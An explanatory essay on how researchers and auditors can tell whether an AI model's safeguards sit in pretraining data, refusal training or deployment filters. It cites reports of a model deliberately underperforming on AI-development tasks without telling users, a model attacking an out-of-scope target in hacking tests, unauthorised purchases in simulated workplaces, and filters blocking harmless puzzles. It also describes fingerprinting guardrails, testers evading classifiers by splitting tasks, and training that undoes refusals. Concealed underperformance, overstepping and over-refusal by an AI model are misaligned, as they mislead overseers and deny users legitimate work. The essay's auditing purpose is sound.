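# How outsiders can check where an AI model's safeguards sit

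## The three places a safeguard can sit, and why the difference matters

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Developers add safeguards, which are any measures intended to stop a model from giving harmful help or behaving harmfully. A safeguard's location is the stage at which it acts, and there are three. A developer can remove dangerous material from the text the model first learns from (pretraining), train the model afterwards to refuse certain requests (post-training), or leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it in the finished product (deployment).

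All three can look the same to a chat user, who asks a question and gets no useful answer. But they behave differently when conditions change. For example, a filter around a product doesn't restrict a stolen copy of the model, whereas a gap in what the model learned is present in every copy. So a developer who says a model "cannot" help with something is also making a claim, often unstated, about where the safeguard sits. Outside researchers, customers and regulators can check some of these claims, depending on what access the developer gives them.

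### From raw text to product

Most developers keep their training process private. The Allen Institute for AI published the full process for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient guide.

A model starts as billions of numbers, called weights, set to random values. During pretraining, a computer feeds the model text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its next predictions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. Most of the information a model can provide about chemistry, French or plumbing comes from pretraining.

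The next phase, which developers call midtraining or annealing, is shorter and uses better text. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the mixture shifting from general web pages towards code, science and worked reasoning while the size of each adjustment to the weights falls almost to zero. Olmo 3 got 100 billion tokens of this, plus a stretch on long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. This matters for anyone trying to locate a safeguard, because a developer could filter the trillions of tokens of pretraining text and then let the same material back in through the midtraining mixture. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately put examples of instructions and answers into midtraining, so even a base model (the model before post-training) has already seen some of what people associate with post-training.

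Post-training turns the base model, which merely continues text, into one that answers questions. Olmo 3 went through the usual sequence: imitation of example answers (supervised fine-tuning), training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Developers who want a model to refuse certain requests normally train it to do so during this stage. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in the middle phases and 45 billion in post-training, so post-training used less than one per cent of the total. That makes it plausible that post-training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place, though token counts alone can't prove it.

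At deployment, developers normally leave the model's weights unchanged and add safeguards around them. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions, which the developer places ahead of each conversation. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, screen what users send (input) and what the model writes back (output). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document published at release on the model's training, tests and safeguards, describes a two-step screen. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model then judges the content and blocks whatever falls in a high-risk category. A classifier can also trigger a fallback, which sends the request to a different and usually weaker model. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions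 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are rerouted to the older Opus 4.8.

Access rules depend on who the user is. OpenAI may move a suspicious account to stricter blocking or ban it, and it gives vetted security researchers more access than the public. Many safeguards also vary by surface, the route by which someone reaches the model: a chat app, a programming interface (API) or downloaded weights. For example, OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions on most of its surfaces, but not on the Chat Completions interface.

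### Absent, suppressed, blocked

Suppose the dyers of Orrel, an invented town, have a secret recipe for a green dye, and a developer promises them that its model will not reveal it. The developer can keep this promise in three ways.

The developer could delete every page about Orrel green before pretraining. The ability is then absent, and the model can't give the recipe when asked, although it may well make up a plausible wrong one. Or the developer could leave the pages in, so that the model learns the recipe, and teach it in post-training to decline. The ability is then suppressed. Or the developer could do neither and rely on an output classifier. The model then writes the full recipe, but the classifier catches it and the user sees a stock apology. In this case the output is blocked, while the ability is fully intact.

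The wording of the reply is weak evidence about which of these has happened. Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know that recipe" as easily as "I can't help with that", and a fallback model will appear not to know the recipe if it never learned it.

More useful is to ask what should happen to each kind of safeguard when something changes.

| What changes | Material left out of pretraining (ability absent) | Refusal taught in post-training (ability suppressed) | Filter at deployment (output blocked) |
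|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The user switches to another surface of the same model | Same gap everywhere | Mostly the same refusals, though a different system prompt can shift them | Behaviour can change, because filters differ by surface |
| (b) The developer switches the filter off | No change | No change; the model still refuses | The recipe appears |
| (c) Someone trains the model further | The ability comes back slowly, and only if the new text teaches the subject | The ability comes back quickly, sometimes after training on unrelated text | Nothing to recover; the filter goes on blocking if it is still in place |
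| (d) The user pastes the missing information into the prompt | The model can work with it | The model usually still refuses | The filter usually still blocks, if it recognises the topic |
| (e) Thieves take the weights, or the developer releases them | The gap travels with the weights | The refusal travels too, but the new owner can train it away | The filter stays behind and the copy answers freely |

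These are only tendencies, but in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found both halves of the contrast between rows (c) and (d) in models they pretrained without certain biology texts. Row (d) is a problem for anyone relying on filtered pretraining data alone, because a chatbot with a search tool can look up the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this could be useful in a closed product, where the provider could let only vetted users' sessions consult a database on the removed subject.

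Unlearning is hard to place. The term covers post-training meant to remove knowledge that a model already has, so a developer who reports it is claiming that the knowledge is absent, although post-training usually only suppresses knowledge. The evidence so far suggests suppression. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training or fewer consistently undid earlier attempts to make post-training safeguards resist tampering. Knowledge can also be absent without any safeguard, perhaps because nobody ever put the recipe online or because the model was too small to retain it. A test showing that a model is ignorant of Orrel green therefore does not show that the developer's filter is the reason.

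The scheme also fits knowledge better than conduct. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is hard to say what it would mean for a tendency to deceive to be "absent" in the way a recipe is. Developers do still try to shape conduct this early. OpenAI lists the composition of Astra's pretraining data among the things it changed to improve the model's behaviour.

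### Safeguards that mix locations

Real products combine these measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers of protection against cyber misuse: refusals from post-training, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of abuse. These layers are easy to think about because each sits in one place, but some safeguards have no single location.

OpenAI trained three of Astra's safeguards into the model's weights but uses its account system to trigger them. For cybersecurity, it trained two refusal boundaries. Under the standard one, Astra helps with a good deal of dual-use work, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. Under the stricter one, which OpenAI applies to accounts it assesses as higher risk, Astra refuses most of that work. OpenAI trained a similar adjustable boundary for biology. In post-training, it also taught Astra age-specific limits, which take effect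 when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18.

This means the table can mislead. Suppose a researcher opens two accounts, one of which OpenAI has flagged, and sees the same question answered in one and refused in the other. Using row (a), the researcher would wrongly conclude that a filter caused the difference, when training produced both refusal boundaries. Switching off the classifiers would not remove the stricter boundary. A stolen copy of the weights would presumably contain both boundaries, without the account system that chooses between them.

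Astra's activation classifiers are another borderline case. They monitor patterns inside the model as it writes, and if those patterns suggest harmful content, the system pauses the reply for a separate check. They act at deployment, but OpenAI has to train new ones for each model because the internal patterns differ.

*Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5, at launch, gave deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI, and that users were not told. The methods were altered prompts, steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal activity as it runs) or light fine-tuning. This one safeguard was therefore spread over the prompt, the internals and the weights, and to an outsider the model would seem not very good at the task. Anthropic has since replaced the safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model.

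Differences in account rules can also provide evidence. In OpenAI's tests of requests to build proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw is usable, Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders. Astra clearly had the ability, but the two percentages don't show how much of the difference came from trained refusals and how much from blocking.

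### What an outsider can reach, and what it can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into categories that later work has largely kept. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, and white-box access gives full access to the model, including the weights and the freedom to retrain them. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as documentation, training data and internal test results. Slightly finer categories are more useful for working out where a safeguard sits.

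Outsiders can start with published documents, because anyone can read them. Reading them doesn't test a safeguard, but they can state its location precisely enough for someone else to test. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) in a test run without its production safeguards, so the claim is about post-training. Many claims are vaguer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

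Queries through an ordinary account show the combined effect of safeguards in all three locations. Casper and colleagues object that black-box access therefore keeps an auditor from studying input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because the results accurately reflect how it behaves in practice. Both points hold, since queries are the right way to test what a product does but a poor way to find out why it does it. Comparing results across surfaces can still turn up hints of a filter.

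An evaluator can learn more if the developer offers special versions of the model to query. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count two such options as black-box access: a switch that turns the classifiers off, and a helpful-only model, which follows instructions without the training to refuse harmful ones. With both, an evaluator can separate the three states without seeing the weights. If the recipe for Orrel green appears when the classifiers go off, a filter was blocking it. If it appears only in the helpful-only model, refusal training was suppressing it. If it appears in neither, it may be absent, or the evaluator may have asked badly. The evaluator still has to trust the developer's description of these versions. Because black-box access can include or exclude them, a reader can infer very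 little from the label "black-box" about which claims about a safeguard's location an audit could have tested.

A fine-tuning interface lets outsiders train the model on their own examples while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It allows them to apply row (c), which helps show whether a capability is suppressed or absent. Charnock and colleagues specify *unfiltered* fine-tuning, which is sensible because a provider that screens the examples adds another safeguard to the experiment. The examples must not contain the recipe, because the model could then learn it from them and the test wouldn't show whether the model already knew it.

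Outsiders who have the weights can run the same test without anyone's permission, and can also directly study and alter the model's internal activity. This access is the best for telling suppression from absence. It doesn't help them check claims about a product's filters, which are not in the weights, and they can't use it to find out why something is absent.

Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, can show when a change happened. *Represented but misread* (2026) used checkpoints from OLMo and from Apertus, another fully open family, to track how models changed after each step of post-training. If the base model can give the recipe and the copy saved after supervised fine-tuning can't, the safeguard sits in post-training. If none of the copies can give it, the explanation lies earlier than post-training.

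Only the training data can directly confirm that earlier explanation. Charnock and colleagues grade what a developer might disclose, from a list of excluded topics and websites, to estimates of how much dual-use material got past the filters, to controlled searches of the dataset. The estimates are the first of these to indicate whether the filters worked, since the list shows only what the developer intended to exclude. Similarly, logs from a deployed system can show that a deployment filter was triggered. Anyone can download Olmo 3's data, training logs, checkpoints and weights, but the download includes no deployment filter to examine. The commercial products that combine all three kinds of safeguard mostly give outsiders only public documents and a text box.

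## What developers' documents say and leave out

Besides the system card, developers often publish a launch post and, for models sold in the European Union, a summary of the training content. Outsiders can rarely confirm what a company writes in these documents, but they still count as evidence because a specific statement can be shown to be false. If a company writes that it ran a test with its classifiers off, an employee, a regulator or a leaked log could show that it didn't. A vague statement may fit almost anything the company did, and the statements about pretraining are much vaguer than the rest.

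### Pretraining: a sentence and a form

The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has one sentence on filtering, in which Anthropic writes that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text and has little to do with safety. Classification means that some program sorted the documents, but Anthropic doesn't give the categories, so the program could have been removing spam or virology papers. Anthropic names no subject that it removed and gives no estimate of how much got through. The sentence also covers the whole training process, so readers can't tell whether the filtering happened in pretraining. An outsider couldn't disprove the sentence by testing what Fable 5 knows about virology.

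The wording has hardly changed since. The same phrase appears in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in the training section of November's card. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5's training data and methods as undisclosed, which seems fair.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI writes that its data went through a processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information", which concerns privacy. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form it completed for the EU market the day before release, gives more detail. In it, OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, names Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) as a source, and describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI also states that it applied safety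 filtering to public datasets before training. That statement would be false if OpenAI had left all safety work to post-training. But OpenAI doesn't define "safety", and a filter that removed only pornography would satisfy the wording.

The form has a separate box for illegal content, where OpenAI mentions keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known ones. Readers can learn little from this about how OpenAI handles dangerous knowledge, since a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is normally legal. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the box for any other relevant information about data processing.

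OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 wrote some of Astra's training data. This text could reintroduce information that a filter had removed. Suppose OpenAI had deleted every web page about Orrel green, the invented dye from the previous section, but GPT-5.6 had already learned the recipe. Astra could then learn it from text that GPT-5.6 wrote. OpenAI's general description of filtering seems to include synthetic text, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether it ran the same filters on that text.

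### Clearer statements about the product

Companies write more precisely about deployment. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic explains that a probe monitors the model's internal activations on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation, and on most interfaces a flagged request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 may search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form of a program that attackers must work from if they don't have the source. Anyone with an account could check whether the service treats the two differently.

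Anthropic also states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have "identical model weights". If so, any difference between them must come from something outside the weights. Anthropic's launch post for the next version, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), uses the phrase "the same underlying model". That probably means the same thing, but it is weaker, because a company could also describe two copies with slightly different fine-tuning that way.

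| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Unspecified cleaning and filtering | Filtering for "quality and safety"; screening for illegal content; changes to the mix of data to improve alignment |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning towards the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave | Training to refuse, to resist jailbreaks, and to apply stricter limits to some accounts |
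| Deployment | Probe, classifier and fallback; system prompt on claude.ai | Classifiers; monitoring of tool use; a policy on when to ask for confirmation |
| Tests that separate training from deployment | Harmful requests with and without the system prompt; cyber tests with safeguards off | Jailbreaks without production safeguards; workplace tasks with and without the confirmation policy |
| Tests of the pretraining filter | None in the training section | None in the training section |

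### Tests that separate one safeguard from another

The most informative tests run the same model twice and change one safeguard. Anthropic did this with the system prompt. It sent harmful requests to Fable 5.1 through the API with no system prompt, then on the claude.ai chat site with the site's own prompt, leaving the production classifiers out both times. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of requests in the first set-up and 99.53% in the second. In other words, the prompt cut harmful responses from about one in 19 to about one in 200. (Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but contained too much practical detail.)

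The older Fable 5 scored 96.94% and 99.54% on the same tests. So the trained behaviour got somewhat worse between the two releases, while the result on the chat site stayed the same. A reader with only the chat-site figures would have missed the decline. The decline matters to companies that build on the API, because they write their own system prompts and don't get Anthropic's.

OpenAI reports a similar comparison, in which it placed models in simulated workplaces and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy reduced the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Most of Astra's caution in these tasks therefore seems to come from training, whereas Sol's depended heavily on its instructions.

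paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a personal blog post, draws attention to another useful pair. In the benchmark table for the 5.1 release, Fable scores 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line. According to paddo, a footnote puts the gap down to cyber safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. With identical weights on both sides, the gap measures the effect of deployment safeguards alone. It measures what they cost legitimate users, though, and not how well they stop attackers.

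Anthropic reports that, with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on flaws in the Firefox browser. It reports no such scores for Fable 5.1, reasoning that because the classifiers fired consistently on every cyber capability test, Fable's results would be nearly the same as those of Opus 4.8. This inference is reasonable, and it makes clear that the safeguard is a filter blocking an ability that is in the weights.

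The biology results also give indirect evidence about the safeguards. Refusals lowered the model's scores on tests of help with known weapons, so Anthropic took several of these scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. On a virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. The model therefore retained knowledge of virology, whatever Anthropic's "classification" removed from the training data. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, and suspects that it may exaggerate some of the model's errors of judgement.

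### Where the labels slip

Both companies deserve credit for labelling their tests, though the labels are less consistent than they look. OpenAI states that it ran its jailbreak tests without production safeguards, and Anthropic promises to mark whether it tested Fable or Mythos.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "no safeguards" and in another as having "more permissive safeguards". The second is more accurate, because the final model still refuses some requests, which is why Anthropic needed the helpful-only snapshot. In most of the card, "Fable" means the model with its classifiers, but in the chapter on harmful requests it means the model with the chat site's system prompt and no classifiers. In its summary of the risk evaluations, Anthropic says it ran them all on the final snapshot, but two pages later it says several biology scores came from the earlier one.

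OpenAI uses the label "Base Model" for workplace results obtained without the confirmation policy. It tested the finished product without that one set of instructions, not a base model in the usual sense. OpenAI ran its tests for users under 18 "with U18 protections in place". It describes both trained limits and system-level protections for teenagers, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed to the results.

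Outside testers' reports can be ambiguous in the same way. 10a Labs, a contractor that sent more than 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1, told Anthropic that "refusal behavior was consistently restrictive" on cyber tasks. That could describe either trained refusals or blocks by a classifier.

The source of Astra's improved alignment is harder to locate. OpenAI credits changes to both the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning. Its evidence is a series of comparisons with Sol. In one, it gave both models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut outside the permitted target. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test without its cyber safeguards, so a deployment filter can't explain the difference. But Astra and Sol differ in both their data and their later training, so comparing the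 finished models can't show which mattered. To find out, OpenAI would need to train a model with the new data and the old grading, or the reverse, which it could do at a small scale.

### How the companies compare with others

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI, which makes Grok, and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta lost 29 points in a year and OpenAI lost 14. The Index predates Astra and the Fable models, so it measures the companies' disclosure habits, not their current cards.

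Part of the fall comes from a change in the measure. According to the Index's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter and added new ones. Only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, so the team gathered the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic. Meta's and OpenAI's scores fell too far to dismiss for these reasons, but the drop in the average probably overstates how much companies' behaviour changed.

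The indicators happen to cover all three locations, though the Index doesn't organise them that way.

| Location | What the Index asks |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | How did the company process its data, for what purpose and with what techniques? Do third parties have direct access to the data? Could outsiders replicate it from the description? |
| Post-training | Which measures did the company take, and against which risks? Did it publish their measured effect, and the code and prompts to repeat the evaluation? |
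| Deployment | What protections exist in the company's own products, for outside developers and for enterprise customers? |

Only one of the 100 indicators covers repeating tests of mitigations, and it concerns post-training. A company could earn full marks on it without testing a pretraining filter. None of the indicators covers whether a test separates one safeguard from another, so even a perfect score would not show where many safeguards sit.

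Training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. Stanford CRFM notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26 for transparency despite releasing their models' weights. Outsiders can test those weights as much as they like, but if they find a gap in what a model knows, the developers' documents will rarely help explain it.

Wan and colleagues also found that companies often published too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reached the same conclusion about several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 card in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Some results depended on internal testing software, very large computing budgets, or configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public API. Simula also compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards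 and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found similar limits at the other two companies, but judged that Anthropic disclosed more than they did about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

Outsiders can't test the configurations that matter most for finding a safeguard. They can't switch off Fable's classifiers or query a helpful-only snapshot, so they usually have to take the most informative tests in a system card on trust.

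### Reasons for saying so little

Commercial secrecy is a good reason for developers to keep the recipe for their training data private, but a weak one for refusing to name the subjects that a filter removed. Anthropic calls its training mix "proprietary", and a detailed recipe would help a competitor. A rival would learn very little about how to build a better model from knowing that Anthropic had deleted certain virology papers, or from knowing a filter's error rate.

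IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though it may not show that a frontier laboratory could do the same. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and enterprise-focused companies generally scored much higher. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid embarrassingly low scores but have little incentive to earn high ones. OpenAI's two documents on Astra fit this explanation, since the company disclosed more about safety filtering on a form that asked about data than in the card, where it chose what to include.

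The other defence of secrecy is security, which makes more sense for a deployment filter than for the list of papers a model never saw. An attacker could exploit a filter's exact thresholds or examples of what gets through. Someone who knows which papers are missing could supply them to the model, but anyone who has those papers already has the dangerous information, and could discover the gap by asking the model a few questions.

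Security may well explain why Anthropic withholds particular details, but it doesn't explain why the training section gives data filtering a single sentence. If security were the main reason, companies should write freely about pretraining and guardedly about filters, and Anthropic does nearly the opposite. It explains the two-stage design of its cyber filter, how it generated attacks to train the classifiers, and how hired testers got partway around them by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published with redactions, has an appendix on how it monitors its internal use of its models, with a section on the limitations of that monitoring.

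A company may also disclose little because it has little to report. If it ran only a light filter, or never measured whether its filter worked, it would have no impressive number to publish. Its model card would read much like those of companies that filter heavily but don't disclose it.

### A statement that someone could check

To make a claim about location checkable, a developer has to name the model version, the stage at which the safeguard acts and the subject it covers, and then give a result with the safeguard and without it. For Orrel green, such statements might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

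- For pretraining: "We removed documents containing the recipe before pretraining, and ran the same filter on midtraining, synthetic and post-training data. In a hand-checked sample, the filter caught 96% of them. We trained two small models that differed only in this filter. The filtered one answered 5% of our recipe questions and the other answered 60%."
- For post-training: "We trained the model to decline. With no system prompt and all classifiers off, it gives the recipe in 2% of attempts. The helpful-only version gives it in 90%."
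- For deployment: "A classifier blocks the recipe in our chat app and API, but not in copies that run on customers' own servers. The recipe gets through in 1% of attempts with the classifier on and 85% with it off."

None of these statements would reveal the recipe, the training mix or the classifier's thresholds. The pretraining statement is the most expensive to support because it requires extra training runs. A developer that can't afford them could still publish the subject and the catch rate, as long as it says it hasn't measured the effect on the model.

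The statement also needs a date, because companies revise their cards. Anthropic changed the Fable 5 card two days after publishing it. One of the changes replaced the description of a safeguard that users originally couldn't see. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three days in September. Both companies list their changes at the top of the document, but anyone who plans to test a claim should save a copy of the version that contains it.

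## What a service's answers reveal about its filters

The easiest way to test a developer's claim is to send questions to its service and study the replies. The wording of a refusal reveals little about where a safeguard sits, but testers can also look at a reply's status codes, its timing and the way the text arrives. Some of this is good evidence of a deployment-time filter, though almost none of it can show that a model lacks an ability.

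### Codes, deletions and delays

A status code is the most direct signal of a filter. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier declines a request, the API returns the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The API returns the same stop reason when the model itself declines, so the category is what points to a filter. An empty category doesn't show whether a filter or the model declined, because Anthropic also leaves it empty when a refusal fits none of its named areas.

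Chat websites often hide filter codes from the user. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, put 80 politically sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen sent explicit filter codes, and Qwen's codes also showed whether the filter had acted on the input or the output. But on the screen, a question DeepSeek's filter had blocked looked the same as one the model had declined.

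Sometimes a service deletes an answer it has already begun. When asked who leads China, Qwen wrote a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, and the website then replaced it with a content warning. This is about the best evidence a tester can get, because it reveals an output filter and shows that the model could answer. A model trained to refuse may start refusing partway through an answer, but its earlier text normally stays on the screen. If the text stops but isn't deleted, the cause could be a filter, a dropped connection or a length limit. On Claude's API, a filter is easy to distinguish from the other causes because, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the API returns the refusal code when a classifier interrupts a reply.

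Repeating a question helps to distinguish input filters from output filters and trained refusals. In four of the five services, every question that triggered an input block did so in all five runs. Of the 349 queries that triggered an output block, only 29 did so every time. This difference is expected, because an input filter checks the same question each time while an output filter checks a newly written answer. Trained refusals can also vary between runs because a model's wording is partly random, so an inconsistent refusal could come from either an output filter or the model's training.

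Response time is a weaker signal. A refusal that arrives before the model could have written a sentence suggests an input filter, but a light server load or a very short trained refusal can also explain it. Filters can also make a service slower. If a developer has switched on automatic fallback, the wait for Claude's first words includes the time spent on the declined attempt. Later turns of that conversation don't have this delay, because the API sends them straight to the fallback model for about an hour.

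### Stock phrases, trigger words and weaker answers

Either a filter or the model's training can produce an identical apology every time. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, and that Llama 3.1 also had stock refusals. Anyone can run Llama 3.1 without a product filter, so training is a plausible cause. Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons, so a fixed sentence from a recent model is somewhat better evidence of a filter. The evidence is stronger still if the sentence arrives all at once, as Baidu's did after some searches, because a model's text normally arrives in pieces.

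If changing a single word changes whether a service refuses, that also suggests a filter, particularly a crude one. One of Anthropic's classifiers is meant to stop people extracting the model's private reasoning, but a developer can trigger it by asking for output with a field called "reasoning". Ablove and colleagues found that Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao stopped the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English. Refusal training can also make a model overreact to alarming words, so a tester needs many paired examples before treating this sensitivity as strong evidence of a filter.

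*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) shows that a block is weak evidence about a model's ability. The benchmark consists of harmless logic puzzles hidden in invented documents, such as shipping receipts. Content filters stopped Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, but on the 14 it answered, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for recovering the facts. Counting blocks as failures would have given it a score of 0.023. Fourteen answers are too few to estimate its average score, but they show that it could solve puzzles of this kind.

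Training and filters can also both restrict the same subject. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the political refusals of DeepSeek's R1 model carry over to models distilled from it (trained on its outputs), which suggests that the refusals come from training. Ablove and colleagues found filters on DeepSeek's chat site, which then ran a different model, V3. A visitor who gets a refusal there can't easily tell whether it comes from the model's training or a filter.

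A sudden drop in quality or change of style may mean that a filter has sent the request to a weaker model, as can happen with Fable 5. Responses from Claude's API include the name of the model that answered. If a provider doesn't give this information, the change could equally be due to a new system prompt, an update, a cheaper copy of the model or random variation between answers.

### Identifying a guardrail by its mistakes

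Every classifier makes its own mistakes, and a tester can use them to identify it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Peering Behind the Shield* for four open-source guardrails (language models used as filters): WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard. For each one, they computed harmless text that it wrongly flags but other guardrails should accept. They added this text to 50 simple questions, sent them to test services they had built, and counted the refusals. To reach output filters, they asked the model to repeat the text.

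They turned the count into a match score:

match score = (min(*r*, *t*) / *t*)²

Here *r* is the share of prompts that the service refuses, and *t* is the share that the guardrail flags when queried directly. A score above 0.5 counts as a match. In a hypothetical case where the guardrail flags 90% of the prompts, a service that refuses 81% scores 0.81 and one that refuses 9% scores 0.01.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on services with either no guardrail or one of ten, built on Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o, and then on 36 combinations of input and output guardrails. It was right every time, and even correctly identified two guardrails that other developers had adapted from LlamaGuard. But the margin was sometimes narrow. In the output test for LlamaGuard 2, a service that actually ran LlamaGuard 3 scored 0.44.

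The team already knew what these services contained, and the method needs a copy of the guardrail to work from. Yang and colleagues didn't test keyword rules or proprietary filters, so the method can't yet identify the classifiers around Claude or GPT-6 Astra. The score also can't exceed 1, so a service that refused all strange-looking text would match every guardrail on the list. To rule this out, a tester should send some unrelated gibberish as a control. A match that survives this check is strong evidence of a deployment-time filter, while a failure to match only makes it unlikely that the service uses one of the guardrails on the list.

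### Testing whether the named model is answering

All of these signals are misleading if the service is running some other model. Because a model's answers vary, an auditor has to compare many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Then:

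MMD = average agreement within the trusted sample + average agreement within the service's sample − 2 × average agreement between the samples

If one model produced both samples, the MMD should be close to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers from the same sample agree at 12 positions on average, while two answers from different samples agree at only 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether 6 is large, the auditor repeatedly compares samples from the trusted copy with each other, and flags the service if its MMD falls in the top 5% of those results. A service that runs the same model as the trusted copy therefore has a 5% chance of being flagged by mistake.

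Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. In simulations, it detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. An auditor who had kept old samples could therefore notice that a developer had retrained a model, perhaps to make it refuse more, but could not tell what the training was for. The team also tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11. If all 31 had served the models they advertised, the test would normally have flagged one or two by mistake.

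The test is much less effective when a provider tries to hide a substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a compressed copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than chance. For smaller models, the rate stayed below 20% even when the compressed copy supplied every answer. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because the provider can use a system prompt to make it give a different one.

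Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token. But an auditor needs the original weights to compare against, and some providers, including Anthropic, didn't offer log probabilities when the team checked in March 2025. The team concluded that no software method reliably catches a determined provider, and they suggest secure hardware instead. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, propose a cryptographic proof.

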